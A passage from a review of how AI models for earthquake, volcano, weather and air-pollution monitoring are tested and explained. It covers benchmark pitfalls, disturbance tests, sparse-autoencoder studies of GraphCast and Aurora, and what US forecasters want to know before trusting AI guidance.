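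Sharing data would especially help researchers test probabilities. If a model gives a 20 per cent chance of eruption on many occasions, an eruption should follow about one time in five. A single volcano that erupts every 20 years cannot provide enough cases to check this, but 40 such volcanoes would provide about 40 eruptions in 20 years. The pooled result might still be wrong for an unusual volcano. Researchers would also have to agree on labels, which is difficult because, as Thorossian notes, observatories define volcanic signals differently.

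### Balanced tests and continuous recordings

Many test sets contain about as many earthquakes as stretches of noise, so a detector's precision can be much lower on live recordings, which are mostly noise. In the PhaseNet study in British Columbia, for example, the Shapley-based rule had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.99, with 50 false alarms in 4,500 noise windows (1.1 per cent). At the same rates, a day of recording at one station, with 2,880 windows and five earthquakes, would produce an average of 4.85 correct detections and about 32 false alarms, so precision would fall to about 0.13.

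To reach a precision of 0.9 with five earthquakes a day, the detector could raise only about one false alarm every two days, a rate of roughly 0.02 per cent. A test with 4,500 noise windows is too small to confirm that rate, because even a detector that met the target would raise about one false alarm on average. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent windows, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Confirming a rate of 0.02 per cent therefore takes about 16,000 noise windows without a false alarm. One station records that many in less than six days, though an operator should spread the test over different seasons and weather.

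Requiring several stations to agree removes many false alarms. Suppose a network has ten stations, each with a false alarm rate of 1.1 per cent, and accepts an event only if at least four stations detect it in the same window. If the false alarms are independent, four or more will coincide only about once every four months. But a storm or a passing train can trigger several stations together, so the network's actual false alarm rate may be much higher.

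Lim, Lapins and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning phase pickers*, tested pickers on recordings from 24 sensors in a borehole at Preston New Road, a shale gas site in the United Kingdom where hydraulic fracturing had set off tens of thousands of tiny earthquakes. They first tried four existing pickers on 750 selected windows, divided equally between P waves, S waves and noise. They then ran the pickers on about ten weeks of continuous recordings and compared the results with a catalogue of 38,452 earthquakes. U-GPD is a version of GPD that Lapins and others adapted in 2021 using recordings from a volcano in Eritrea.

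| Picker | Result on selected windows | Catalogue earthquakes found | New earthquakes, as a share of the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseNet | Best precision and recall | 94.6% | 41.2% |
| U-GPD | Precision and recall between 0.44 and 0.64 | 76.6% | 21.6% |
| GPD | Precision and recall between 0.44 and 0.64 | 59.5% | 5.0% |
| EQTransformer | Precision 0.81, recall 0.77 | 45.8% | 2.1% |

EQTransformer came second on the selected windows but last on the continuous data. The limited overlap between successive windows may have contributed to the last place. EQTransformer works better with heavy overlap, but it then took more than 14 hours to process one hour of recordings, so Lim and colleagues used less. A seismic network that needed results in real time would have had to do the same.

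The continuous test also showed that false alarms can occur at several sensors at once. Lim and colleagues counted a candidate event only when PhaseNet picked P-waves at four or more sensors within 0.2 seconds. They checked 250 of these candidates by eye, and only 139 were earthquakes caused by the fracturing. Another 87 were waves that travelled down the borehole from above and arrived only between 8 am and 4 pm, which suggests that people working at the site caused them. PhaseNet had correctly picked real waves, but from the wrong source, so its heatmaps for these picks could have looked reasonable. A simple filter based on the expected speed and direction of the waves cut the share of unwanted events from 44.4 to 2.8 per cent.

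### Different models with the same score

Training involves chance because a network usually starts from random weights and processes the training examples in random order. Myren, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty*, measured the effect by training 720 copies of PhaseNet. They compared three approaches: training from scratch on Italian recordings, adapting a network already trained on a worldwide dataset, and adapting only half of that network. For each approach, they used five amounts of training data, 12 random selections of regions per amount, and four starting points per selection. They tested the copies on earthquakes in northern and southern Italy, and took the Italian training data only from the regions between.

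With about 10,000 recordings, fully adapting the existing network gave the highest average recall, but with 30,000 or more, training from scratch did better. With these larger datasets, most of the variation in F1 came from randomness in training rather than from the choice of regions. With the smallest amount of data, the half-adapted network was clearly the worst on average, but a team that trained each version once would have had a 2 per cent chance of ranking it first.

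Such mistakes are more likely when the approaches perform similarly. Suppose two approaches have true average recalls of 0.80 and 0.81, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. A team that trains each once will choose the worse one about 24 per cent of the time. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to about 6 per cent. A published improvement of 0.01 from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new picker is better.

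In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem that test scores do not reveal, which they called underspecification. The training data and the test score do not determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce. They trained several copies of a network to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. The copies scored almost the same on the usual test but differed much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two phase pickers could differ in the same way if one had learned to recognise P waves and the other a ripple from the recorder's digital filter.

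An operator can look for such differences by testing several trained copies of a model under conditions expected in service, such as a new instrument or a noisier site. The tests have to include the exact copy that will be deployed, since one copy's results are a poor guide to another's. Explanations might also help operators choose between copies with equal scores, but researchers would first have to show that copies with more plausible heatmaps usually perform better when conditions change.

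### Test data too close to the training data

Recordings from the same station or fault can resemble each other closely. If a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the place. Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, warn that random splits overstate how well Earth science models will work elsewhere. Keeping all recordings of an earthquake in the same set only partly solves the problem, because the two sets can still share stations. *Does High Signal-to-Noise Ratio Identify Better Training Data for Seismic Deep Learning?* (2026) acknowledges that in one experiment all 349 test stations also appeared in the training data, although no earthquake appeared in both sets.

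The same problem is more obvious with maps. Suppose a map shows 50 landslides, each covering 200 grid cells, and a developer puts a random 20 per cent of the cells in the test set. About 40 cells of every landslide will be in the test set and the other 160 in the training set, so the test will contain about 2,000 landslide cells but no landslide that is new to the model. If the developer instead holds back ten whole landslides and the model finds eight of them, the score is a better measure of performance on new landslides but is much less certain. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

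Thorossian recommends three ways of splitting seismic data: holding out whole stations, testing on a later period than the training data, and holding out whole regions. Holding out stations tests whether the model relies on a station's spectral fingerprint, while using a later period tests whether it still works when noise or volcanic activity changes. The split should match the planned use. For example, an observatory that will run a model only at its existing stations has more reason to test it on next year's data than on another country's.

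### Accuracy and activity in weather forecasts

Weather researchers have their own shared benchmark, WeatherBench, which stores forecasts from AI and physics-based models on common grids. The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the forecast at grid point i, oᵢ is the value in the reference data and wᵢ is the area that the point represents. The reference is normally an analysis, which estimates the state of the whole atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model.

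Scoring forecasts by squared error favours cautious ones. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal probability, and none on the other. A forecast that puts all the rain on one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 10 millimetres at both towns, giving a total squared error of 200, so its average is 100. A forecast of 5 millimetres for each town always has a total squared error of 50. The second forecast scores better but never predicts what happens. A weather service that relies on it and issues warnings at 8 millimetres will never warn either town.

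Neural networks trained to minimise squared error learn to forecast in this way. ECMWF trains the single-forecast version of its AI system on this measure, and its *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists overly smooth forecasts, with too little variation at scales below 1,000 kilometres. *Forecast verification using information and noise*, an ECMWF report, adds that most scores depend on how much a forecast varies as well as on its true skill.

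This is why ECMWF also measures activity, or how much a forecast varies. *Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, 2024) plots both measures for several AI models at forecast ranges of one to ten days. All the AI models varied less than the real atmosphere, but most scored better on accuracy than the physics-based forecast, especially at longer ranges. ECMWF's own AI model gained accuracy without becoming smoother as the forecast went on. FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, gained a lot of accuracy after day five but lost much of its activity, and came to resemble the average of many forecasts. ECMWF already had such an average, so it removed FuXi from its public charts.

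A model can also forecast separate variables accurately while getting the relationship between them wrong. Kelp and colleagues describe a version of Microsoft's Aurora model that forecasts individual air pollutants well up to five days ahead but fails to preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone. A benchmark that scores each pollutant separately will not reveal this error.

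### Record-breaking heat

Forecasts matter most in extreme weather, but it is too rare to have much effect on an average score. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on temperature and wind records around the world. The physics-based forecast did better, and the AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. The team published the study in *Science Advances* in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

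Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. An AI model trained on squared error forecasts an average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based model forecasts one of them. Selecting only the days when a record fell also favours forecasts that tend to be too hot. A forecast that predicted a record every day would be useless, but it would miss none of the records.

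They instead compared ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, since weather services usually correct raw forecasts before using them. The Brier score for each event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The overall score in the table extends this to the full range of temperatures.

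| Ensemble | Overall improvement on raw physics-based ensemble, 72 hours ahead | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | – | – | 39–45% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but partly because it forecast too many: 0.72 records occurred for each one it forecast, compared with 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 for the raw physics-based ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the raw ensemble, even those made 12 hours ahead.

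The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 record-breaking cases for the year. ERA5, an older ECMWF reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records 72 hours ahead. The AI ensembles had learned details of the operational analysis, especially in mountains, that counted as errors against ERA5.

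Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provided a more independent check. WeatherNext 2 still beat the raw physics-based ensemble on records, but its advantage 72 hours ahead was 10 per cent instead of 24. This is good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast record heat at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022, although it covers only one year and one variable. The result does not apply to the single-forecast models that Zhang and colleagues tested. According to Physics World, that team is now testing AI ensembles too.

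### The aftershock network and the two-parameter model

A benchmark comparison can also mislead if the competing method is weak. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake, using calculated stress changes in the surrounding rock. The network, which had 13,451 adjustable parameters, scored 0.85 on the same scale as the detection scores above, while a standard measure called Coulomb stress change scored 0.58.

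The team then looked for a physical interpretation and found that a few simple quantities, including the largest change in shear stress, accounted for almost all of the pattern in the network's predictions. The network seemed to have learned which kind of stress controls aftershocks.

In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the neural network's score of 0.85 for forecasting aftershock locations using logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, with two parameters. They reached 0.86 when they replaced the stress calculations with distance from the main earthquake and average slip on its fault. Stress changes weaken with distance, so the network may have learned little more than that aftershocks cluster near the fault and spread more widely when slip is greater.

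The physical interpretation summarized the network's output well, but it did not show that the network had found anything new. It suggested that a simple model would do, because a single quantity that reproduces nearly all of a network's predictions should score about as well as the network. The high benchmark score did not show that the network had found anything new either, since Coulomb stress was such a weak baseline. Comparing the network with the simplest reasonable model resolved whether it had, and developers could easily make the same comparison for any monitoring model.

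### Faults that benchmarks and explanations have revealed

Benchmarks have mainly revealed how often a model fails and under what conditions. They showed that pickers miss long-period earthquakes, that EQTransformer performs poorly on continuous borehole recordings, and that the raw physics-based ensemble of 2022 gave too little warning of record heat. Researchers have not shown that explanations can reveal faults like these. A heatmap describes one output at a time, so it cannot show whether events forecast with 20 per cent probability happen one time in five. When PhaseNet misses an earthquake, its probabilities may stay so close to zero that there is little to explain.

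Explanations have revealed shortcuts that worked on both the training data and the test data. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag passed its benchmark because the test pictures had the same tags. Explanations can also help find the cause of a known error. A relevance map helped the landslide researchers discover that their software had filtered out an earthquake before it reached the network. Simple tests could have exposed both faults, but someone would have needed pictures from another source in the first case and a reason to check the filter in the second.

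Explanations therefore have the greatest advantage where suitable test data do not exist. A volcano observatory can hold out one station at a time to test whether a model relies on features specific to one station, but that will not reveal a fault common to all its stations, such as the same digital filter in every recorder. A heatmap could miss that fault too, as the filter ripple example showed.

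## Tests of physical behaviour and of a model's internal workings

Physics or simple logic sometimes determines how a model's output should respond to a change, even without labelled data to test it on. Researchers can change the input or part of the network and see how the output responds. Such tests have exposed faults in models with excellent scores, although a model can also pass them for the wrong reasons.

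### Disturbing a weather model

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model, had learned how the atmosphere moves or only which weather map usually follows another. In the real atmosphere, a disturbance spreads at a limited speed, but nothing in the model's training enforced this, so they expected a local change to affect the whole globe at once.

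They started from an average of past winters or summers, so that nothing else would be developing at the same time. Pangu-Weather would normally change this average state, x̄, a little at each step. They calculated that change, N(x̄) − x̄, and subtracted it every time:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is the model, x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at step t, and f is an optional steady push, such as heating. Without a disturbance, the average state never changes, so any change must come from the disturbance.

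| Disturbance | Response of Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|
| Heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics around 120°E | Winds converged along the equator, and waves spread into both hemispheres over 20 days |
| A trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific | A storm formed at the surface to the east within two days, and others followed |
| A dip in pressure at mid-height, with no matching wind | Air flowed towards the low, then turned to blow around it within six hours |
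| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic | It grew into a hurricane only if it started more than about 5 hPa deep |

All four responses agreed at least roughly with theory and observation, and the effects spread outwards from the disturbance. The third experiment is the most convincing, because a low without wind around it is rare outside the tropics, so the model is unlikely to have seen one in training. The wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 metres per second after three, turning clockwise as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers put the low on the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as it should. The trough and the Atlantic low were typical patterns calculated from past weather, so a model that had only learned what usually follows them might have passed those tests.

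Hakim and Masanam acknowledge that they chose the experiments subjectively and did not run the same ones on a physics-based model, which limits what passing them can prove. When they removed all the moisture from the air, the hurricane decayed, as it should. But it would also have decayed if the model's response to moisture were several times too strong, and Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison in which GraphCast's was about ten times too strong. A weather centre could catch such an error by also running each disturbance through its physics-based model and deciding beforehand how large a difference to accept.

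### Taking observations away

A weather centre also needs to know what will happen if a satellite fails. ECMWF tested this on its AI model, AIFS, and its physics-based model, the IFS. Both start from an analysis that the physics-based system builds from observations. The researchers rebuilt the analyses for two three-month periods in 2022 and 2023, leaving out one type of observation each time, and ran both models from the rebuilt analyses. They did not retrain AIFS on the poorer analyses.

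Removing observations made both models worse by broadly similar amounts, but AIFS usually lost more. For high-level tropical winds five days ahead, its error grew by at least twice the percentage that the IFS's did when the researchers removed ground and aircraft measurements, satellite microwave data or satellite infrared data. Outside the tropics, though, AIFS lost at most about six hours of skill, meaning that a five-day forecast became about as accurate as a forecast six hours longer had been with all the observations. With nothing removed, AIFS was ahead of the IFS by half a day in the northern hemisphere and a day or more elsewhere.

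The researchers suggest two reasons for the larger losses. AIFS adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting state matter more. The poorer analyses also differ from those it was trained on. For example, removing the ground and aircraft measurements lowered the average pressure at high latitudes by up to 2 hPa. Retraining AIFS briefly on the poorer analyses would help separate the two causes, because it should remove only the second.

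Dramsch told ECMWF that forecasts remained robust in tests like these. That fairly describes AIFS, but its input had no gaps, because the physics-based system had already filled in for the missing observations. ECMWF is also developing a model that forecasts directly from observations, without this step. When the researchers withheld observations from a very early version, its losses were up to a hundred times those of the IFS.

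A small loss of accuracy when observations are removed is not always a good sign, either. Removing measurements of how navigation-satellite signals bend in the atmosphere degraded AIFS forecasts much less than IFS forecasts at a height of about 20 kilometres. But AIFS forecasts were already less accurate at that height, so they probably had less accuracy to lose.

### Moving the recording window

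Phase pickers work on windows cut from a continuous recording. Starting a window a fraction of a second later doesn't change the ground motion, so the picker's score for an arrival should hardly change. Park, Delbridge and Shelly (2024), in *Making phase-picking neural networks more consistent and interpretable*, report that the scores of popular pickers can change a great deal with such a shift. An operator who raises the threshold to remove false picks may therefore lose real ones because of where the windows happened to start.

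Part of the problem comes from how these networks condense a recording. Suppose a layer keeps every fourth value, starting with the first. From 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 it keeps 0 and 8. If the window starts one sample later, the values are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the layer keeps two zeros and loses the spike. An anti-aliasing filter prevents this by smoothing the values first. If the filter replaces each value with the average of itself and the next three, the layer keeps 0 and 2 in the first case and 2 and 0 in the second, so some of the spike always remains.

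Park and colleagues added such a filter to a widely used picker and changed its training to use a series of shifted copies of one recording at each step. On recordings of the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California, the new training made the scores much more consistent. With both changes, the scores rose and fell with the signal-to-noise ratio.

This check led to a repair, which the heatmap studies rarely did. It worked because the researchers knew the right response and which part of the network could prevent it. The test needs no labels, so a volcano observatory could run it on its own recordings. But a picker that relied on the ripple from a recorder's filter would pass, because the ripple moves with the wave.

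### How sparse autoencoders and ablation work

Unlike the tests so far, mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers developed it mainly for language models. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few "features", which people may find easier to interpret.

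MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied one to GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and updates 512 numbers at each point through 16 layers. The method had four steps:

1. Run GraphCast on weather from 1979 to 2019 and save the 512 numbers at every point in layer 8. This produced 2.39 billion lists of numbers.
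2. Have the autoencoder calculate the strength of 4,096 possible features for each list, keep the 32 strongest and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the original list from those 32 features, and adjust the autoencoder until the rebuilt lists come close to the originals.
4. Map where and when each feature is active, and compare the maps with known weather.

In symbols, with v for the original list:

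a = TopK(W₁(v − b)), and v̂ = W₂a + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b is a constant, TopK keeps the largest values, a holds the feature strengths, and v̂ is the rebuilt list. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, the pattern of numbers that feature adds to the list.

In an invented example, the list is (3.8, 3.4), b is zero and the autoencoder may keep one of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their strengths are 3.8, 3.4 and 5, so it keeps the third and rebuilds the list as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), leaving a remainder of (0.8, −0.6). If the third direction stands for a cyclone, neither original number would have shown the cyclone on its own.

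A map shows only that a feature and a cyclone occur together. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers change its strength, add the remainder back and let the rest of the network run as usual. Any change in the forecast must come from this alteration. In the example, setting the strength to zero, called ablation, leaves (0.8, −0.6), while increasing it by 10 per cent gives (4.1, 3.8).

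### Cyclones and mesh points in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette found features that matched tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers, tropical rain belts and daily heating. They tested the cyclone feature against hand-drawn outlines on weather maps from 2019 to 2021. It marked cyclone locations with an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single number in the layer. This is impressive given that cyclones cover only about one point in 10,000, but precision, recall or both must have been below 0.5.

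Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. The researchers suggest that the model inferred the ice from the weather but note that they showed only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks every year, so a feature that followed cold air could show much the same pattern. Years with unusually little ice for their temperature would better distinguish the two explanations.

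Some features were active at particular points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather. The mesh comes from dividing a 20-sided solid into smaller and smaller triangles, and points from the early divisions have longer connections. It is unclear whether these features harm the forecasts.

The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The features it found also had daily and seasonal rhythms, so a rhythm alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything. The trained model's features looked much more like weather, but the researchers judged this by eye from the 20 most active features of each model.

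They then changed the strength of the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Strengthening it gave faster winds and lower central pressure, weakening it did the opposite, and the storm kept roughly the same track. The largest increase, 50 per cent, produced an impossible runaway storm. For moderate changes, the wind and pressure still balanced as they should around a hurricane:

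g × ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here g is gravity, ∂Z/∂r is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre, v is the wind speed around the storm, r is the distance from the centre and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The result shows that GraphCast uses this feature to set a storm's strength. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that later layers may have corrected the imbalance, so the result is weaker evidence that the feature itself contains the physics of a hurricane.

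Features also depend partly on the autoencoder used to extract them. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) follows Hurricane Dorian with a different layer-8 feature and repeats some measurements with five random seeds. It cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. An auditor should therefore train several autoencoders and rely mainly on features that recur.

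### Pollution chemistry in Aurora

Microsoft adapted its Aurora model to air pollution by training it on past analyses from CAMS, Europe's atmosphere monitoring service, which uses a conventional chemical model. In its developers' tests, Aurora matched or beat the CAMS forecasts on 76 per cent of targets. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Aurora had also learned the chemistry.

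Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) into nitric oxide (NO) and an oxygen atom, which goes on to form ozone. NO also reacts with ozone and turns back into NO₂. When the two processes balance,

J = k[NO][O₃] / [NO₂]

where J is the rate at which sunlight splits NO₂, k is a known constant and the brackets mean concentrations. The researchers calculated J from 12-hour forecasts. The CAMS map was smooth and made chemical sense. Aurora's was noisy, with a pattern of small squares left by the way the network divides up the map, and it had large gaps where at least one concentration was zero or negative. The formula fails at night and near fresh emissions, but that applies equally to CAMS.

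In a second test, the researchers added NO and NO₂ to the starting state at every location and height, and repeated this for a year of forecasts. With 5 parts per billion (ppb) of each, surface ozone fell in 89 per cent of grid cells after 12 hours, and its median was 6.1 ppb lower. A fall is the right response, since extra NO destroys ozone, but some of the ozone values were negative. After three days, the median was 0.5 ppb higher than without the added gases.

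The size of the fall in ozone is harder to judge. Each molecule of NO destroys one of ozone in this reaction, so the added NO accounts for up to 5 ppb of the fall, and night-time reactions of NO₂ might account for the rest. Running the same disturbance through a chemical model would show how large a fall to expect. Adding 5 ppb even over remote oceans also creates an atmosphere unlike any in the training data, which excuses some odd behaviour but not the negative concentrations in ordinary forecasts.

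A smaller addition of NO, 0.5 ppb, raised Aurora's predicted ozone in parts of the Amazon region, central Africa and Southeast Asia. That could be correct, because gases from forests change how ozone responds to NO. But Aurora does not represent those gases, so it may have learned only that these regions behave differently. In that case, its predictions would be wrong if the forests changed.

Aurora also failed to track wildfire smoke. In July 2022, CAMS showed a plume of carbon monoxide from fires in Galicia, Spain, moving north for two days. Aurora started from the same plume but had largely smoothed it away after one day. It did the same with plumes from fires in Alaska and Russia. The model receives no information about continuing fire emissions. The error barely changes an average score, but it matters to people downwind because they breathe the smoke at its peak concentration.

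Hu and colleagues then trained 48 sparse autoencoders, one for each block of Aurora's central network. These captured more than 93 per cent of the variation in most stages but only 78 to 79 per cent in the deepest ones, so the features leave out about a fifth of the variation there. Some features resembled plumes or the boundary between day and night. Another was active almost entirely along a single line of latitude, a pattern with no physical meaning.

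Removing the highest-ranked feature changed Aurora's surface ozone forecast by an average of 0.84 ppb worldwide and by up to 24 ppb in single grid cells, so Aurora does use the feature. But removing it changed several pollutants at once, in patterns that fitted no chemical process. The researchers had ranked features by how much of the network's activity they accounted for, and removing anything that large is likely to change a forecast. A random alteration of the same size would be a useful comparison. The researchers suggest checking next whether any feature follows known rates of chemical production and loss.

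The simpler tests were more informative in this case. They revealed negative concentrations and lost plumes, which are definite faults that a developer can work on, while the autoencoders mostly showed that Aurora's internal workings are hard to interpret.

### Whether physical behaviour should be a requirement

Kelp and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the Aurora study, want institutions to judge a model's physical behaviour separately from its forecasting skill. Their white paper, written for the US National Academies' plan for Earth science from 2028 to 2037, sets five priorities:

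- choose and document training data carefully, and trace forecasts back to the examples that influenced them
- study how fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a new task, affects its physical behaviour
- test models on extremes and unfamiliar conditions, including controlled disturbances
- examine models' internal features and the effect of altering them
- check finished models against physical laws, rather than relying on laws built in during training

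To support this work, they recommend open datasets for physical evaluation, a shared standard for reporting the results, and a research programme on the safety of Earth science models. Under the standard, a developer might state how closely a model conserves mass and whether a given change in emissions produces the expected change in a pollutant. Outsiders could verify such statements only if they had access to the model's weights.

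Kelp and colleagues call existing explanation methods "largely correlational", because an explanation can identify the right inputs even if the model's computation has nothing to do with physics. That reason is correct, but the label is too sweeping. Blanking out an input and rerunning the model is as much a causal experiment as removing an internal feature. Both show what the model depends on, but not whether that dependence matches how the atmosphere works. Kelp and colleagues accept a similar limit for disturbance tests, which they say cannot prove that a model uses physical mechanisms.

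In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding goal, taken from climate modelling, which is to know which component of a model causes a particular success or failure. They distinguish this from knowing that the model performs well and from knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs. In their view, explanation methods show only how outputs relate to inputs.

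Climate modellers often achieve the third. One US climate model became unstable when researchers simulated the last ice age. Restoring an older version of the cloud-particle component fixed the problem, and the researchers found wrong particle concentrations in the newer version. The same approach has worked for an AI weather model that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the fault to a mathematical step that treated the globe as a flat, repeating map and so mishandled the poles. A version designed for a sphere ran stably for up to a year. A heatmap would have been little help, because the fault was not in the input. Park and colleagues' repair of the phase picker is a similar success.

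Even in climate models, researchers cannot always trace a fault to one component, because the components interact. Tracing faults is harder still in a network like Aurora, where nobody assigned specific functions to the parts.

### Models built from readable parts

O'Loughlin and colleagues want scientists to build known physics into AI models, which is close to Rudin's argument for readable models. They describe a network for simulating convection whose final layers force it to conserve energy and water. An unconstrained network was more accurate in the climate it had trained on, but the constrained one was more accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer.

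Kelp and colleagues are less optimistic. They say that scientists know only some of the relevant laws, that enforcing these can stop a model from learning anything unexpected, and that constraints have not consistently improved accuracy. The two positions can be reconciled by distinguishing certain laws from approximate ones. Conservation of energy is certain, so building it into a model is unlikely to exclude a correct answer, whereas an approximate rule about clouds could. A constrained model still needs testing for everything the constraint does not cover.

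For earthquakes, Park, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Phase-picking Model That Imitates Human Workflow*, divide the task as an analyst would. A conventional trigger finds stretches worth examining. One neural network takes a zoomed-out recording and estimates the probability that it contains an arrival. Another takes a zoomed-in section and estimates a probability for each possible arrival time. *Divide and conquer* (2025), the team's journal article, explains why separate probabilities help. PhaseNet's single score cannot distinguish a definite arrival with a blurred onset from a doubtful arrival with a sharp one. With separate probabilities, an operator could keep the definite arrival in the catalogue but give it little weight when calculating the location.

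When this system misses an earthquake, an analyst can see which step failed and replace only that step. But the analyst still can't read the two networks inside the steps, and either could learn a shortcut. The networks' probabilities also depend on the training labels. Park, Stevens and Delbridge (2026), in *Predictive Distributions as a Data-Driven Indicator for Phase-Pick Confidence*, altered the training labels and found that the errors carried over into the timing probabilities. If analysts habitually mark S waves a tenth of a second late, the network will probably mark them late too, and assign those times high probability. An operator would want to compare the new design with PhaseNet on the same continuous recordings before switching, because a clearer process could still produce worse picks.

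### Responses nobody thought to test

Like direct queries of a model, disturbance tests are limited to the responses somebody thought to check. Pangu-Weather's four good results, for example, don't show how it handles record heat, where AI models of its type have done worse than physics-based ones. Sparse autoencoders find features without being told what to look for, but a person still has to recognise that a feature is a problem.

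General physical laws reduce this weakness because they apply to every output. While the model is in service, software can check each forecast for positive concentrations and conservation of mass without anyone having to suspect a particular fault. Passing such a check proves little, however, because a forecast can conserve mass and still put a hurricane over the wrong coast.

Where no such laws are known, as with the signals before an eruption, researchers can still test a model by changing its input in ways that should make no difference to the result. They can shift the recording window, or recalculate the two horizontal components of a recording as if the seismometer had been turned by 30 degrees. The rotation doesn't alter the ground motion, so a general-purpose model that picks seismic-wave arrivals should find nearly the same ones. A large change would be a warning, though not necessarily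 a fault in a model built for a single station, where the direction of shaking can help to identify the source.

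## What users, operators and rules require before deployment

The people who run a monitoring model decide which tests it has to pass. US weather forecasters who assessed new AI products mostly wanted to know how well the products had performed and to try them out. Operators have mainly published evidence of performance. The European Union's AI Act does not require anyone to explain most monitoring models, and even its rules for high-risk systems do not require an explanation check.

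### What forecasters wanted to know

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters from different US National Weather Service offices between October 2021 and May 2022. Nine examined an experimental neural network that predicts what form thunderstorms will take, such as a rotating supercell or a long line of storms. The other seven examined an experimental random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicts the chance of hail at least 2.54 centimetres across.

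Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information about a forecasting product as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning a new product and once for using it on duty. At least half the forecasters rated each of seven items essential in both situations. Four concerned performance: comparing the product with observations, and knowing how it fails, how its past forecasts turned out and how it compares with other products. The other three were being able to interact with the product, seeing which inputs produced an output, and knowing what the input variables are.

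One of the 20 items was knowing what the product treated as most important, with attribution heatmaps as an example. Cains and colleagues do not list it among the 13 items that at least half the forecasters considered essential in either situation, though some may still have considered it useful. At least half did consider it essential, when learning a product, to know why it works or fails, and a heatmap might help with that.

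During the interviews, the forecasters read about six aspects of their product and sorted them by their effect on trust.

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How past forecasts turned out | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Modelling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storms only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
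| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Use with a different weather model (storms only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

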